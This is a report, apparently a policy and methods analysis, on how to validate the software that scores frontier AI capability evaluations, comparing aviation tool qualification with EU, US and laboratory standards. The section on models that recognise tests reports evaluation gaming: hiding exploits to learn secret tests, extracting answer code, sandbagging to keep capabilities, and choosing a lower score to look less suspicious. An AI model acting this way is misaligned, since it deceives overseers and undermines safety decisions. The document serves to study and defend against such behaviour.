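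METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with a person verifying their judgements. It also recommended deliberately trying to defeat the review processes, including the review of code changes, to find what gets past them. Anthropic's monitoring covered 10% of Claude Code use, and METR wanted this closer to 100%. That recommendation applies directly to the debugging of Opus 4.6, which took place through Claude Code. These measures would address the risk better than a general promise to monitor it, but none of them replaces testing whether the repaired harness gives the right score.

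### When the subject of a test can recognise it

Engineers can expect a coverage analyser to behave on a real aircraft program much as it did on their small test programs, because the code it examines is passive and will not conceal an untested branch or alter the analyser's report. A language model, however, may detect that it is being tested, deliberately do badly or interfere with the scoring.

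Models under test have already interfered with evaluations. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, but noted that prompt and task wording can affect the rate.

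Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the greater danger when an evaluation is meant to rule out a capability. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a longer-term goal. Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview had several submissions to an AI research task with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. In that case, the model was concealing a shortcut rather than honest ability.

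Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it context indicating that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its capabilities or block its deployment. OpenAI reports that the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in the main test, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, and that it scored 100% on two other sets of questions with and without the incentive. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that Apollo had found not to sandbag on any of these tasks.

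The model's written reasoning complicates this result. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation in 52% of the main test's samples with the incentive, compared with 0% without it. In some samples, the model explicitly called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". The artificial incentive itself probably made the model suspect a test.

The 52% applies only to this test, and the corresponding figure across all of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 was 22.1%. The 52% is not a sandbagging rate, and it does not mean that half of the scores were wrong. Two explanations fit the correct answers. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised a test of honesty and behaved accordingly.

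The samples without clear signs of awareness help to separate these explanations. If every sample counts equally, the model gave wrong answers in 0.4% of all samples. Even if all those errors fell among the 48% without clear signs, the error rate there would be only about 0.8%. The model therefore answered correctly almost every time even when it did not say that it suspected a test, which is good evidence against sandbagging that depends on its stated belief about whether it is in a test.

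A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence about beliefs the model does not state. OpenAI cautions that reasoning about oversight may not remain readable there as training continues. Anthropic reports that a technical error exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning to the reward signal in 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. This kind of error could teach a model to leave out revealing thoughts. A future drop in the 52% figure could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

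A model that recognises a test may still not know how to distort the result. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. Forkast, a news site, reports that in about 70% of these samples the model was completely wrong about what the test measured, and so chose ineffective strategies. This is some reassurance for now, but better models may not make the same mistake.

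A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes its finding that deception increased slightly more than in previous models, although the effect was still modest. This experiment measured honesty, and the equivalent for a rule-out would be to repeat a dangerous-capability test with the representation suppressed and look for a higher score. An unchanged score would be some reassurance, provided the intervention had not damaged the model's ability to do the task.

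Apollo could compare GPT-5.5's answers with and without the incentive, on questions that the model could clearly answer. Most threshold evaluations lack this advantage, because when a model fails to design a weapon or break into a network, nobody knows beforehand whether it could have succeeded. Even if every part of the harness worked as intended, the score could be too low because the model recognised the test. Ordinary tool qualification would not detect this, because it checks only the tool and assumes that measuring an object does not change how it behaves.

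### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular result and bring different experience, but they depend on the developer for much of what they use. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, and advises them on how to get the best performance. This is a sensible guard against a poor scaffold. But if Codex itself limits the model's performance on some kind of task, the outside result will be too low for the same reason as OpenAI's own. Agreement between the two results would then be weak evidence about whether the model has the capability.

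METR also used its own ReAct scaffold and tasks. Its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much with the treatment of cheating that it considered none of them robust. Even the standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is not fully independent even though METR is an external evaluator, because a fault in OpenAI's harness could have affected both organisations' judgements.

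Access can limit a review in simpler ways. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards. OpenAI says a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards.

The developer may also control what outsiders publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of its Opus 4.6 report. It let METR publish several significant disagreements, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point. Anthropic also revised its report after METR's first draft, resolving two significant issues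 and six minor ones. Outside review can therefore improve a developer's work even under these restrictions, but readers have to trust that the developer would also have allowed a more damaging conclusion to be published.

A separately written harness would add a different kind of evidence. If a second team writes its own scaffold, environments and scorers from a description of the capability, without copying the developer's code, its harness is unlikely to contain the same bugs as the developer's. The two sets of results could still share some causes of error. The developer may serve the wrong model version to both teams, both teams may use the same open-source framework, or the model may recognise both tests. If both teams have the same language model write their code, the two harnesses may also contain the same mistakes.

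The second harness must also be good enough to draw out the model's abilities. If the second team gets a higher score and has ruled out cheating and false credit, the developer's score was too low. A matching low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the second team may have built a weak scaffold. It is best to run both the developer's scaffold and a separate one, and to investigate any large difference before ruling out the capability.

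A second team can check the scoring without building a full second harness, which is expensive. The team can write new scorers from the task instructions and apply them to stored attempts, including a sample of those the developer marked as failures. Because the attempts are already complete, the team does not need access to the model, and the model cannot change its behaviour in response to the check.

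## What laws, standards and published practice now require

No specific rule in the EU or the United States requires a developer to have a second team rescore its model's attempts at evaluation tasks. Existing rules and guidance cover evaluations in some detail, but most of that detail concerns how hard developers should try to draw out a model's capabilities and what they should disclose. Very little concerns whether the evaluation software works.

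### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details.

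The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may show in another way that it complies with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties, for example by requesting information or ordering a recall.

Before a signatory puts a new model on the market, its evaluations must have three properties:

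- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological shortcomings.
- External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A scorer that rejects correct answers would undermine internal validity, so the Code covers the harness in principle. However, it largely leaves the developer to show that the harness works. Its examples of suitable evidence include large samples, repeated runs in different environments and detailed inspection of the model's attempts, but not tests of the software on cases with known answers. The Code's definition of reproducibility is an even weaker check on the software, since METR's results would have met it even with the mistaken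 penalty.

The Code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The drafters evidently understood that underestimating a model's capabilities is the dangerous error. Signatories must provide this support, but they do not have to show that their teams found the bugs. Teams must also have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

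The requirements for elicitation are stricter. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users will have. A developer could not easily defend a cyber rule-out based on 2 million tokens if a realistic attacker would use 100 million.

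Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, taking into account under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. This could work well for a developer that has measured its scorer's errors. If the scorer rejects 15% of valid solutions and credits no failures, a true success rate of 50% will appear as 42.5%, so a developer whose threshold is 50% should act when the measured rate reaches 42.5%. A developer that hasn't measured these errors can only guess the margin, and the Code does not specifically require the measurement.

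A signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report before release. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities, and must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five is a very small number for finding scoring errors. If the scorer marked 10% of attempts wrongly, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one error, which somebody would still have to notice. With 50 samples, the chance would be over 99%. The AI Office can request more samples, but it has to know when to ask.

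The report must also describe any use of the model in evaluating models. A signatory that had a model debug the software that was testing it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office. The Code doesn't require a person to review the model's changes. The public may see only a summary of the report.

Two exceptions let a low score reduce later scrutiny. The first allows signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations during development, including automated ones, that need not meet the standards of rigour. A faulty test could therefore delay closer evaluation of a model already in internal use, although the developer must still complete a full assessment before release. The second exempts signatories from the normal requirement to involve outside evaluators when a model is similarly safe to an earlier one. One condition is that the model scores no higher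 on relevant benchmarks, so an understated score could help a developer avoid the independent check that might have exposed the error. To address this, the Code requires the comparison to include a margin for measurement error.

### American state laws and the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. A developer that breaks the law for the first time faces a fine of at most $1 million, which the Attorney General can seek in court, and the maximum rises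 to $3 million for repeat violations.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit that covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors will examine the models' risks and mitigations. The wording DLA Piper quotes favours the narrower reading, in which the audit covers only compliance with the section on frameworks.

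On that reading, the audit covers the harness mainly where the developer has made commitments about it. If the company's framework says it will compare its scorers with human judgement, the auditor can check whether staff did so. If the company commits only to running capability evaluations, it could pass the audit with a scorer that rejects valid work. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires the framework to cover governance practices that ensure the developer carries out its own processes, which gives an auditor some reason to examine how staff run and change the evaluations.

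The auditor will have more independence than today's outside reviewers. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. An auditor could use this right to request evaluation code and logs. The public will get a "high-level summary".

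It's less clear what the auditor would test the code against. Skadden notes that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. That phrase comes from financial auditing, which has no established way to check code that scores hacking tests, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

The Illinois law otherwise resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. These laws concentrate on frameworks, disclosure and incident reports. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins found no equivalent to the Illinois audit in California or New York. In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. As introduced,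 neither bill contained technical requirements for evaluation code.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor appointed under the accord might examine an evaluation harness, but these commitments do not require anyone to test one.

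### Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, contains the most direct requirement for software, although it was not written with AI in mind. An accredited laboratory must validate the systems it uses to collect, process, record and report data before using them. It must also authorise, document and validate any later changes, including configuration changes, and systematically check its calculations and data transfers.

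For an evaluation harness, these rules would cover the code that runs the tasks, the scorer, the token limits and the statistical analysis. A systematic check of calculations might well have caught METR's penalty. The standard deals separately with whether a test method suits its purpose. It also requires laboratories to monitor their results, for example by testing blind samples or comparing results with other laboratories.

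A laboratory may treat commercial off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated if the software is in general use and the laboratory uses it as designed. An AI evaluator might claim this allowance for the Inspect framework, but the claim is debatable because Inspect is open-source rather than commercial. Even if the allowance applied, it would not cover tasks, scorers and prompts that the evaluator wrote itself.

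The standard binds only laboratories that seek accreditation. Under the EU Code, an outside evaluator needs expertise in the risk, technical skill and suitable security, but not accreditation. The Illinois auditor likewise needs demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. A developer can therefore meet both sets of requirements without anyone validating the harness as the standard requires for a water laboratory's software.

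### Government guidance on automated evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary, voluntary practices for technical staff. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and international guidance published in July still relied on this first draft. NIST has since issued a draft of another document, AI 200-2, on a framework called TEVV-Athlon, and is taking comments until 6 October (NIST, 2026).

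*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is non-binding international guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The guide's section on evaluation code recommends that evaluators number each version so that they can trace every result to the code that produced it, build the harness from separate, interchangeable modules, and document the harness's known limitations.

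The advice on running the code is more useful for finding faults. Evaluators should start with small runs on part of the data and check that the logs are complete before paying for a full run. They should keep the full logs of the tested model and any model judge, along with the model version, the provider, all settings and an identifier for the exact state of the code. When something looks wrong, they should read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. They should also compare early results with published ones, since a hosting company may be serving a degraded version of the model.

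When a model scores the answers, the network recommends comparing its scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, evaluators can use 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keep the rest for the reported result, though the network says the right split depends on the case. Keeping the questions separate prevents an overstated score, but on a small test of 50 questions, the final score might depend on only 10 to 15.

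The guide does not cover tests of safeguards or agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The network says that the practices still apply to many agentic evaluations, but refers readers elsewhere for guidance on scaffolds and isolated test environments, where many of the faults in hacking and AI research tests occur.

NIST has also published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. It reports that, when applied to results from 22 language models, statistical models called generalised linear mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. This helps evaluators choose an analysis, but the code that runs it can still contain bugs.

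### Guidance from OpenAI, STREAM and CAISI

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance starts from the claim an evaluation is meant to support. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs the strongest credible set-up, and a claim about safeguards needs the strongest credible attack. A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. The guidance's advice on choosing a "harness" covers only the scaffold.

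OpenAI recommends that evaluators look for five problems in every assessment: exploited scoring, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. It also wants future standards to require reports to disclose the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The five problems are a good list of symptoms, but the list relies on reviewers recognising them in the results and includes no procedure for testing the software beforehand. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, although its advice on elicitation would tend to raise the models' scores for dangerous capabilities.

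The most detailed reporting standard comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A reviewer awards one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Several criteria concern the harness:

- How the developer wrote the grading criteria and controlled their quality.
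- Which model graded the answers, and whether anyone compared it with human graders or another automated grader.
- Which model version the developer tested, with which safeguards active and which elicitation techniques.
- How many runs there were, how uncertain the result is, and what happened under alternative conditions.

Developers should also state which scores would rule a capability out and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. Knowing how long they had would have been useful for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic evaluated under time pressure. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can give it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

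McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades how an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself, so a report on a badly flawed test can comply. In one of their examples, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model's true score on such a test is 65%, but the scorer rejects a tenth of its correct answers. The developer would report 58.5% and could wrongly treat it as strong evidence that the capability is absent, even after describing the threshold, the scorer and the uncertainty in full. That disclosure would help only if it gave outsiders enough information to find the scoring error.

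CAISI's suggested practices are closer to engineering advice, though mainly about cheating. It advises evaluators to stop the model from editing files used in scoring, and says they can add hidden tests that check different values from the visible ones. It recommends starting transcript review with AI reviewers that flag too much, giving them the intended solution, combining several reviewers' judgements and storing human labels for later checks. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, while models in its cyber evaluations may install software packages and visit approved websites.

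CAISI also wants benchmark authors to specify what access a model should have. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified stated no clear preference about internet access, and CAISI, which was allowing it, learned from others' published transcripts that they were not. Most of CAISI's remedies remove undeserved credit and would do less to find successes that were wrongly scored as failures.

### Coverage of the harness

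The table compares what each text contains on the software and the settings. The entries for Illinois assume the narrower reading of the audit.

| Text | Whom it binds | Code correctness | Scorer checks | Elicitation | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, as one way to comply with the AI Act | Resources and time to fix bugs | Internal validity, with scoring methods disclosed | Must match likely misusers and expected use | Required, by a method the developer chooses |
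| ISO/IEC 17025 | Accredited laboratories | Validation before use and after changes | Covered by general validation | Nothing specific to AI | Monitoring and comparison of results |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | Nobody unless enacted | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
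| White House accord | Nobody | Possible through outside auditors | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| International network's guide, building on the NIST draft | Nobody | Versions, modules, trial runs and debugging | Model judges compared with people | Separate tuning data and recorded settings | Full logs and code identifiers |
| OpenAI guidance | Nobody | Search for broken tasks | Search for unfair or exploited scoring | Strongest credible set-up for capability claims | Disclosure of set-up and budget |
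| STREAM | Nobody | None | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| CAISI practices | Nobody | Fixes for task loopholes | Protected files and hidden tests | Realistic rules and access | Shared transcripts or configurations |

No text in the table limits how often a scorer may reject valid work, or specifically requires anyone to measure that rate. The texts focus most on model judges, and several recommend comparing these judges' decisions with people's. They cover unit tests and text matching less, although those methods caused the large errors in CORE-Bench and SWE-bench.

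Analysis code is also poorly covered. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to check their calculations, but none of the AI-specific texts requires a developer to run the analysis on simulated results with a known answer. These texts also do not restrict the changes a model makes to the software testing it. The EU Code requires a developer to disclose this use of the model, but does not require a person to approve each change.

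Finally, neither the EU Code nor the guides specifically require a developer to confirm that the network is closed before a hacking evaluation begins. That check would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises. The Code does require signatories to protect against a model copying itself out of the company, for example with isolated environments, and the guides recommend isolation partly to prevent cheating.

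## What qualifying an evaluation harness would involve

Tool qualification would require testing the whole harness. Confirming that a network is closed before a hacking test is one small example of such testing. In aviation, the evidence a tool needs depends on what an error in it would do, who would notice the error, and which other checks the developer drops because of the tool's results. No aviation standard covers AI evaluations, so asking these questions about a harness is an argument by analogy.

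*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar proposal. It examines a Google DeepMind safety case that argued a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them from its developer. The review objects that without independent verification of the evaluation infrastructure, a score may reflect flaws in the testing software, or even sabotage by the model, instead of the model's ability. It also warns that without configuration management, results for one version of a model do not carry over to later versions.

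### A hypothetical cyber evaluation

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. In its example, the danger is that the model could help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests the model on hacking challenges, estimates how well apprentices do on them, and argues that the model does worse than they do. The argument also depends on the claims that the evaluation contained no material errors and that the evaluators drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk requires.

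Suppose the test has 120 challenges, each with a secret string to find, and the model attempts each one ten times without human help. Apprentices succeed 40% of the time, so the developer sets that as the threshold. The model succeeds in 384 of its 1,200 attempts, or 32%. The developer rules out the capability, releases the model with ordinary safeguards and cancels the expert red teaming it had planned in case of a higher score.

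| Component | Error that would lower the score | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Task environment | A missing file makes a challenge impossible | Someone who runs a known solution or reads failed attempts |
| Scaffold and limits | The model loses a password it found, or runs out of tokens | A team that tries a different scaffold or a larger budget |
| Scorer | It rejects a correct answer | Someone who checks the attempts marked as failures |
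| Analysis code | It leaves out successful attempts | Anyone who recalculates the score from the individual results |

None of these errors gives the model a new ability, so the components resemble verification tools. But if the developer also uses the harness for training, with the scorer supplying the reward, a scoring fault could change the model itself, and the scorer would be closer to a criterion 1 tool.

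Some components are much easier to check than others. A second person can use a short program to recalculate the 32% from the individual results. Another short program can search the 816 failed transcripts for the secret strings. If one turns up, either the scorer rejected a correct answer or the model found the string and did not submit it. Independent checks like these could remove the need to qualify the analysis code and much of the scorer. They would not help with the environment or the scaffold. If a missing file stops the model at the first step, the secret string will not appear in the transcript, and the attempt may look like an ordinary failure at a hard task.

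### When a low score replaces other checks

The developer used the low score to justify cancelling the red teaming and doing without stricter safeguards. This resembles criterion 2, which covers using a tool's result to justify dropping another process. If the harness is wrong, there is no red team that might discover the hacking ability, and no stricter safeguards to limit the damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows a similar step.

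If the red teaming goes ahead whatever the score, and the developer claims only that the model failed these challenges, the harness could still miss a dangerous ability, but the developer would no longer skip the red teaming because of its result. This case is closer to criterion 3, which requires less evidence at the most critical software levels.

The harness might not need to be qualified if an outside team repeated the evaluation with its own environments, scaffold and scorers, and the developer relied on the outside team's result. Having several experts review the same score would not be a substitute, because none of them would have repeated the evaluation. Red teaming with the developer's scaffold might not be enough either, since the scaffold could limit the model's performance in both tests.

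Developers can fairly object that people, not scores, make these decisions. Qualifying the harness would have added little to Anthropic's AI research rule-out for Claude Opus 4.6, which depended mainly on staff judgement. However, a low score can also lead people to stop investigating. A developer could settle the matter by listing, before the evaluation, the checks it would skip if the score were low. If it would skip none, there is little case for treating the harness as a criterion 2 tool.

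How much evidence a criterion 2 harness would need is less clear, because aviation also takes the software level into account and AI has no agreed equivalent. According to Pothon, the committee wrote DO-330 so that other industries could use it, but each industry has to define its own criteria and way of choosing a level. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that no standard specifies how much assurance is enough for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves.

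A developer could therefore collect good validation evidence without having a harness that is formally qualified in the aviation sense. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction.

### Written requirements

As an operational requirement for the example, "measures hacking ability" would be too vague to test. Testable requirements could include the following:

- The scorer accepts the correct string in any capitalisation and with any surrounding text.
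- Every attempt starts with the same files, and nothing remains from earlier attempts.
- When the scaffold shortens its record of a long attempt, it keeps passwords and details of open connections.
- If a server or tool stops responding, the harness marks the attempt as invalid, not as a failure.

The requirements also need to cover how the components work together. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault between two programs in an evaluation on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The benchmark's scorer runs the reference solution on the database to produce the correct result, and leaves the database in that state. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which uses the score without reading the database again.

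Chen's harness scored each attempt after the session ended. By then, the database contained the reference solution's result instead of the agent's, so the harness was comparing the reference solution with itself. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 attempts. When Chen replayed the agents' stored actions in a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. A written requirement that scoring leave the environment unchanged would have given someone a reason to test whether it did.

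Most of a harness can be tested against known right answers. The scorer should accept a correct string, the environment should contain the necessary files, and the analysis code should add up the results correctly. A more basic objection, that a harness has no specification to test against, does apply to the final score. Engineers can work out what a coverage analyser should report for a small program, but nobody knows the right score for a new model.

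Aviation authorities have recognised that DO-178C does not suit machine-learning systems, because the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that the standard's principles can still apply to the fixed documents that govern an AI system, such as its standing instructions, because people can assess these separately from the model. A similar argument applies to most harness code, which is also separate from the model and behaves predictably. A model judge does not behave predictably, so evaluators have to measure how often it makes mistakes.

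The objection still holds for elicitation. Tests can show that a scaffold keeps passwords as intended, but no specification defines how well the model would perform with the best possible scaffold.

### Reference solutions

Zhu and colleagues recommend showing that each task is set up correctly by having an automatic solver carry out a reference solution. The solver should use the same containers, tools and time limits as the model so that it can also reveal a missing package or a limit that is too tight.

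The number of solutions needed depends on the size of the error the developer wants to find. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of valid solutions. Each reference solution then has a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that *n* independent solutions all pass is 0.95 to the power *n*. For a 95% probability of seeing at least one rejection, that chance must be no more than 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

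The developer therefore needs 59 solutions. If the scorer accepts all 59, this is good evidence that it rejects fewer than 5% of valid solutions, but not that it rejects none. A scorer that rejects 2% would still accept all 59 about 30% of the time.

If the scorer rejects one solution and the developer repairs the scorer, rerunning the same 59 mainly shows that the repair worked. The developer needs new solutions to find out whether similar faults remain. A developer that wants to allow for one rejection from the start needs 93 solutions.

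A model well below the threshold needs less evidence. In the example, the model scored 32% against a threshold of 40%, so the scorer would have had to reject a fifth of all valid solutions to hide a model at the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to other scores:

| Measured score | Rejection rate that would hide a true rate of 40% | Reference solutions needed, if all pass |
|---|---|---|
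| 39.6% | 1% | 299 |
| 38% | 5% | 59 |
| 36% | 10% | 29 |
| 32% | 20% | 14 |
| 20% | 50% | 5 |

The table assumes the scorer never credits a failure. This is the cautious assumption for a rule-out, because any undeserved credit would mean the model's true success rate was even lower. The table leaves out weak elicitation and random variation between runs, so the developer still needs some margin for those.

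The figures also depend on the solutions being independent and about as varied as what the model might submit. Fifty-nine solutions by one engineer may all use the same tools and answer format, so all 59 could miss the same fault. In one of Chen's experiments, a faulty scorer required exact wording. The standard reference solution passed, and only a correct answer in a different accepted form exposed the fault. The scoring errors in CORE-Bench similarly affected correct answers that differed slightly from the expected ones.

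In the example, the developer could reuse the correct solutions that different apprentices have already produced in setting the 40% baseline. The solutions should also cover as many challenges as possible. A fault often affects only one challenge, so sixty solutions to three challenges would reveal almost nothing about the other 117.

The hardest challenges are the most difficult to check. If nobody has solved a challenge, its author may have made it impossible by mistake. Leaving such challenges in the test lowers the score and makes it easier to rule out a capability, so the developer should also calculate the result without them.

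### Attempts that must fail

The harness must also reject attempts that should fail. The simplest such attempt comes from an agent that does nothing. Chen reproduced the database fault with an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye, and the harness recorded the database as correct.

Wrong attempts should also include plausible mistakes. For the hacking test, these could be the secret string from another challenge, an attack that crashes the server without revealing anything, or a confident report of success with no string. By the same calculation as for reference solutions, it takes 59 independent wrong attempts to have a 95% chance of exposing a scorer that marks 5% of failed attempts as correct.

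False credit can distort comparisons between models as well as hide the rejection of valid work. Correcting the fault in Chen's harness lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points, and the agent with the highest original score fell to third. A developer could therefore be wrong to rule out a capability because a new model scores no higher than an older, safe one, even if both scores are too high.

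### Planted faults

Developers who test a harness with known solutions and wrong attempts need some evidence that these tests would find a fault. One way to get it is to plant faults in the harness and see whether the tests detect them.

Chen planted seven kinds of fault in 21 variants and ran eight checks on three targets, two parts of τ-bench and an artificial task domain. The planted fault measurably changed the scorer's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations of variant and target, and the checks detected 54 of those. All three misses came from one variant, a scorer that concealed its internal errors. The check for such errors found nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable". A developer should treat "not applicable" as unresolved, not as a pass.

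The detection rate of 54 out of 57 might not hold for unknown faults, because Chen designed both the faults and the checks. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) warns that artificial faults may not represent real ones, and also tests its method on 250 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in ten agent systems. Evaluation teams could do the same with published harness faults, although those ten systems were agents rather than evaluation harnesses. For example, they could remove a Python package, set the tolerance for a numerical answer to zero, or let a default value replace the scorer's verdict. They could test the analysis code on simulated results with a known answer, which would probably have revealed METR's regularization mistake.

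The test cases must be able to reveal the fault. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Testing it only with random negative numbers reveals almost nothing about whether the code handles its input correctly, because the right answer is always zero. Similarly, a challenge that needs little memory cannot reveal a memory limit that is too tight.

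Planted faults can also test the people who review results. A manager could introduce a fault that lowers the score in a trial run of a familiar model, without telling the reviewers. If they accept the lower score as normal variation, the developer should not count on them to notice a real fault.

Not every harness allows this kind of testing. Chen's method requires creating a fresh environment, recording its state, calling the scorer directly and replacing the scorer with a faulty version. The method did not work on a second benchmark because of how that benchmark's framework was built. Designing a harness for such tests from the start is therefore easier than adding them later.

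### Reading failed attempts

Transcripts show how the scorer handled the model's own answers, which may differ from the reference solutions that people wrote to test it. If the scorer in the example rejected 5% of valid solutions, about 20 of the 816 recorded failures were really successes. A reviewer would have to read about 120 randomly chosen failures for a 95% chance of including at least one of these successes, and would then have to recognise it. That is about twice the number of reference solutions needed for the same chance of exposing the fault, because most of the recorded failures are genuine. The extra work is worthwhile when the model solves tasks in ways that the reference solutions do not cover.

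A language model can do much of the first reading, but someone then has to check the model too. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that evaluating the evaluator leads to an endless regress, and reply that even imperfect log analysis provides useful information and usually costs less than running more attempts. For rare problems, they recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, since people can easily discard the false alarms. This suits a rule-out, where the reviewer is looking for a few hidden successes.

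DO-330 also sets a stopping point for tools that check other tools. By analogy, the developer could stop after testing the log reader on transcripts with known faults and having a person check a sample.

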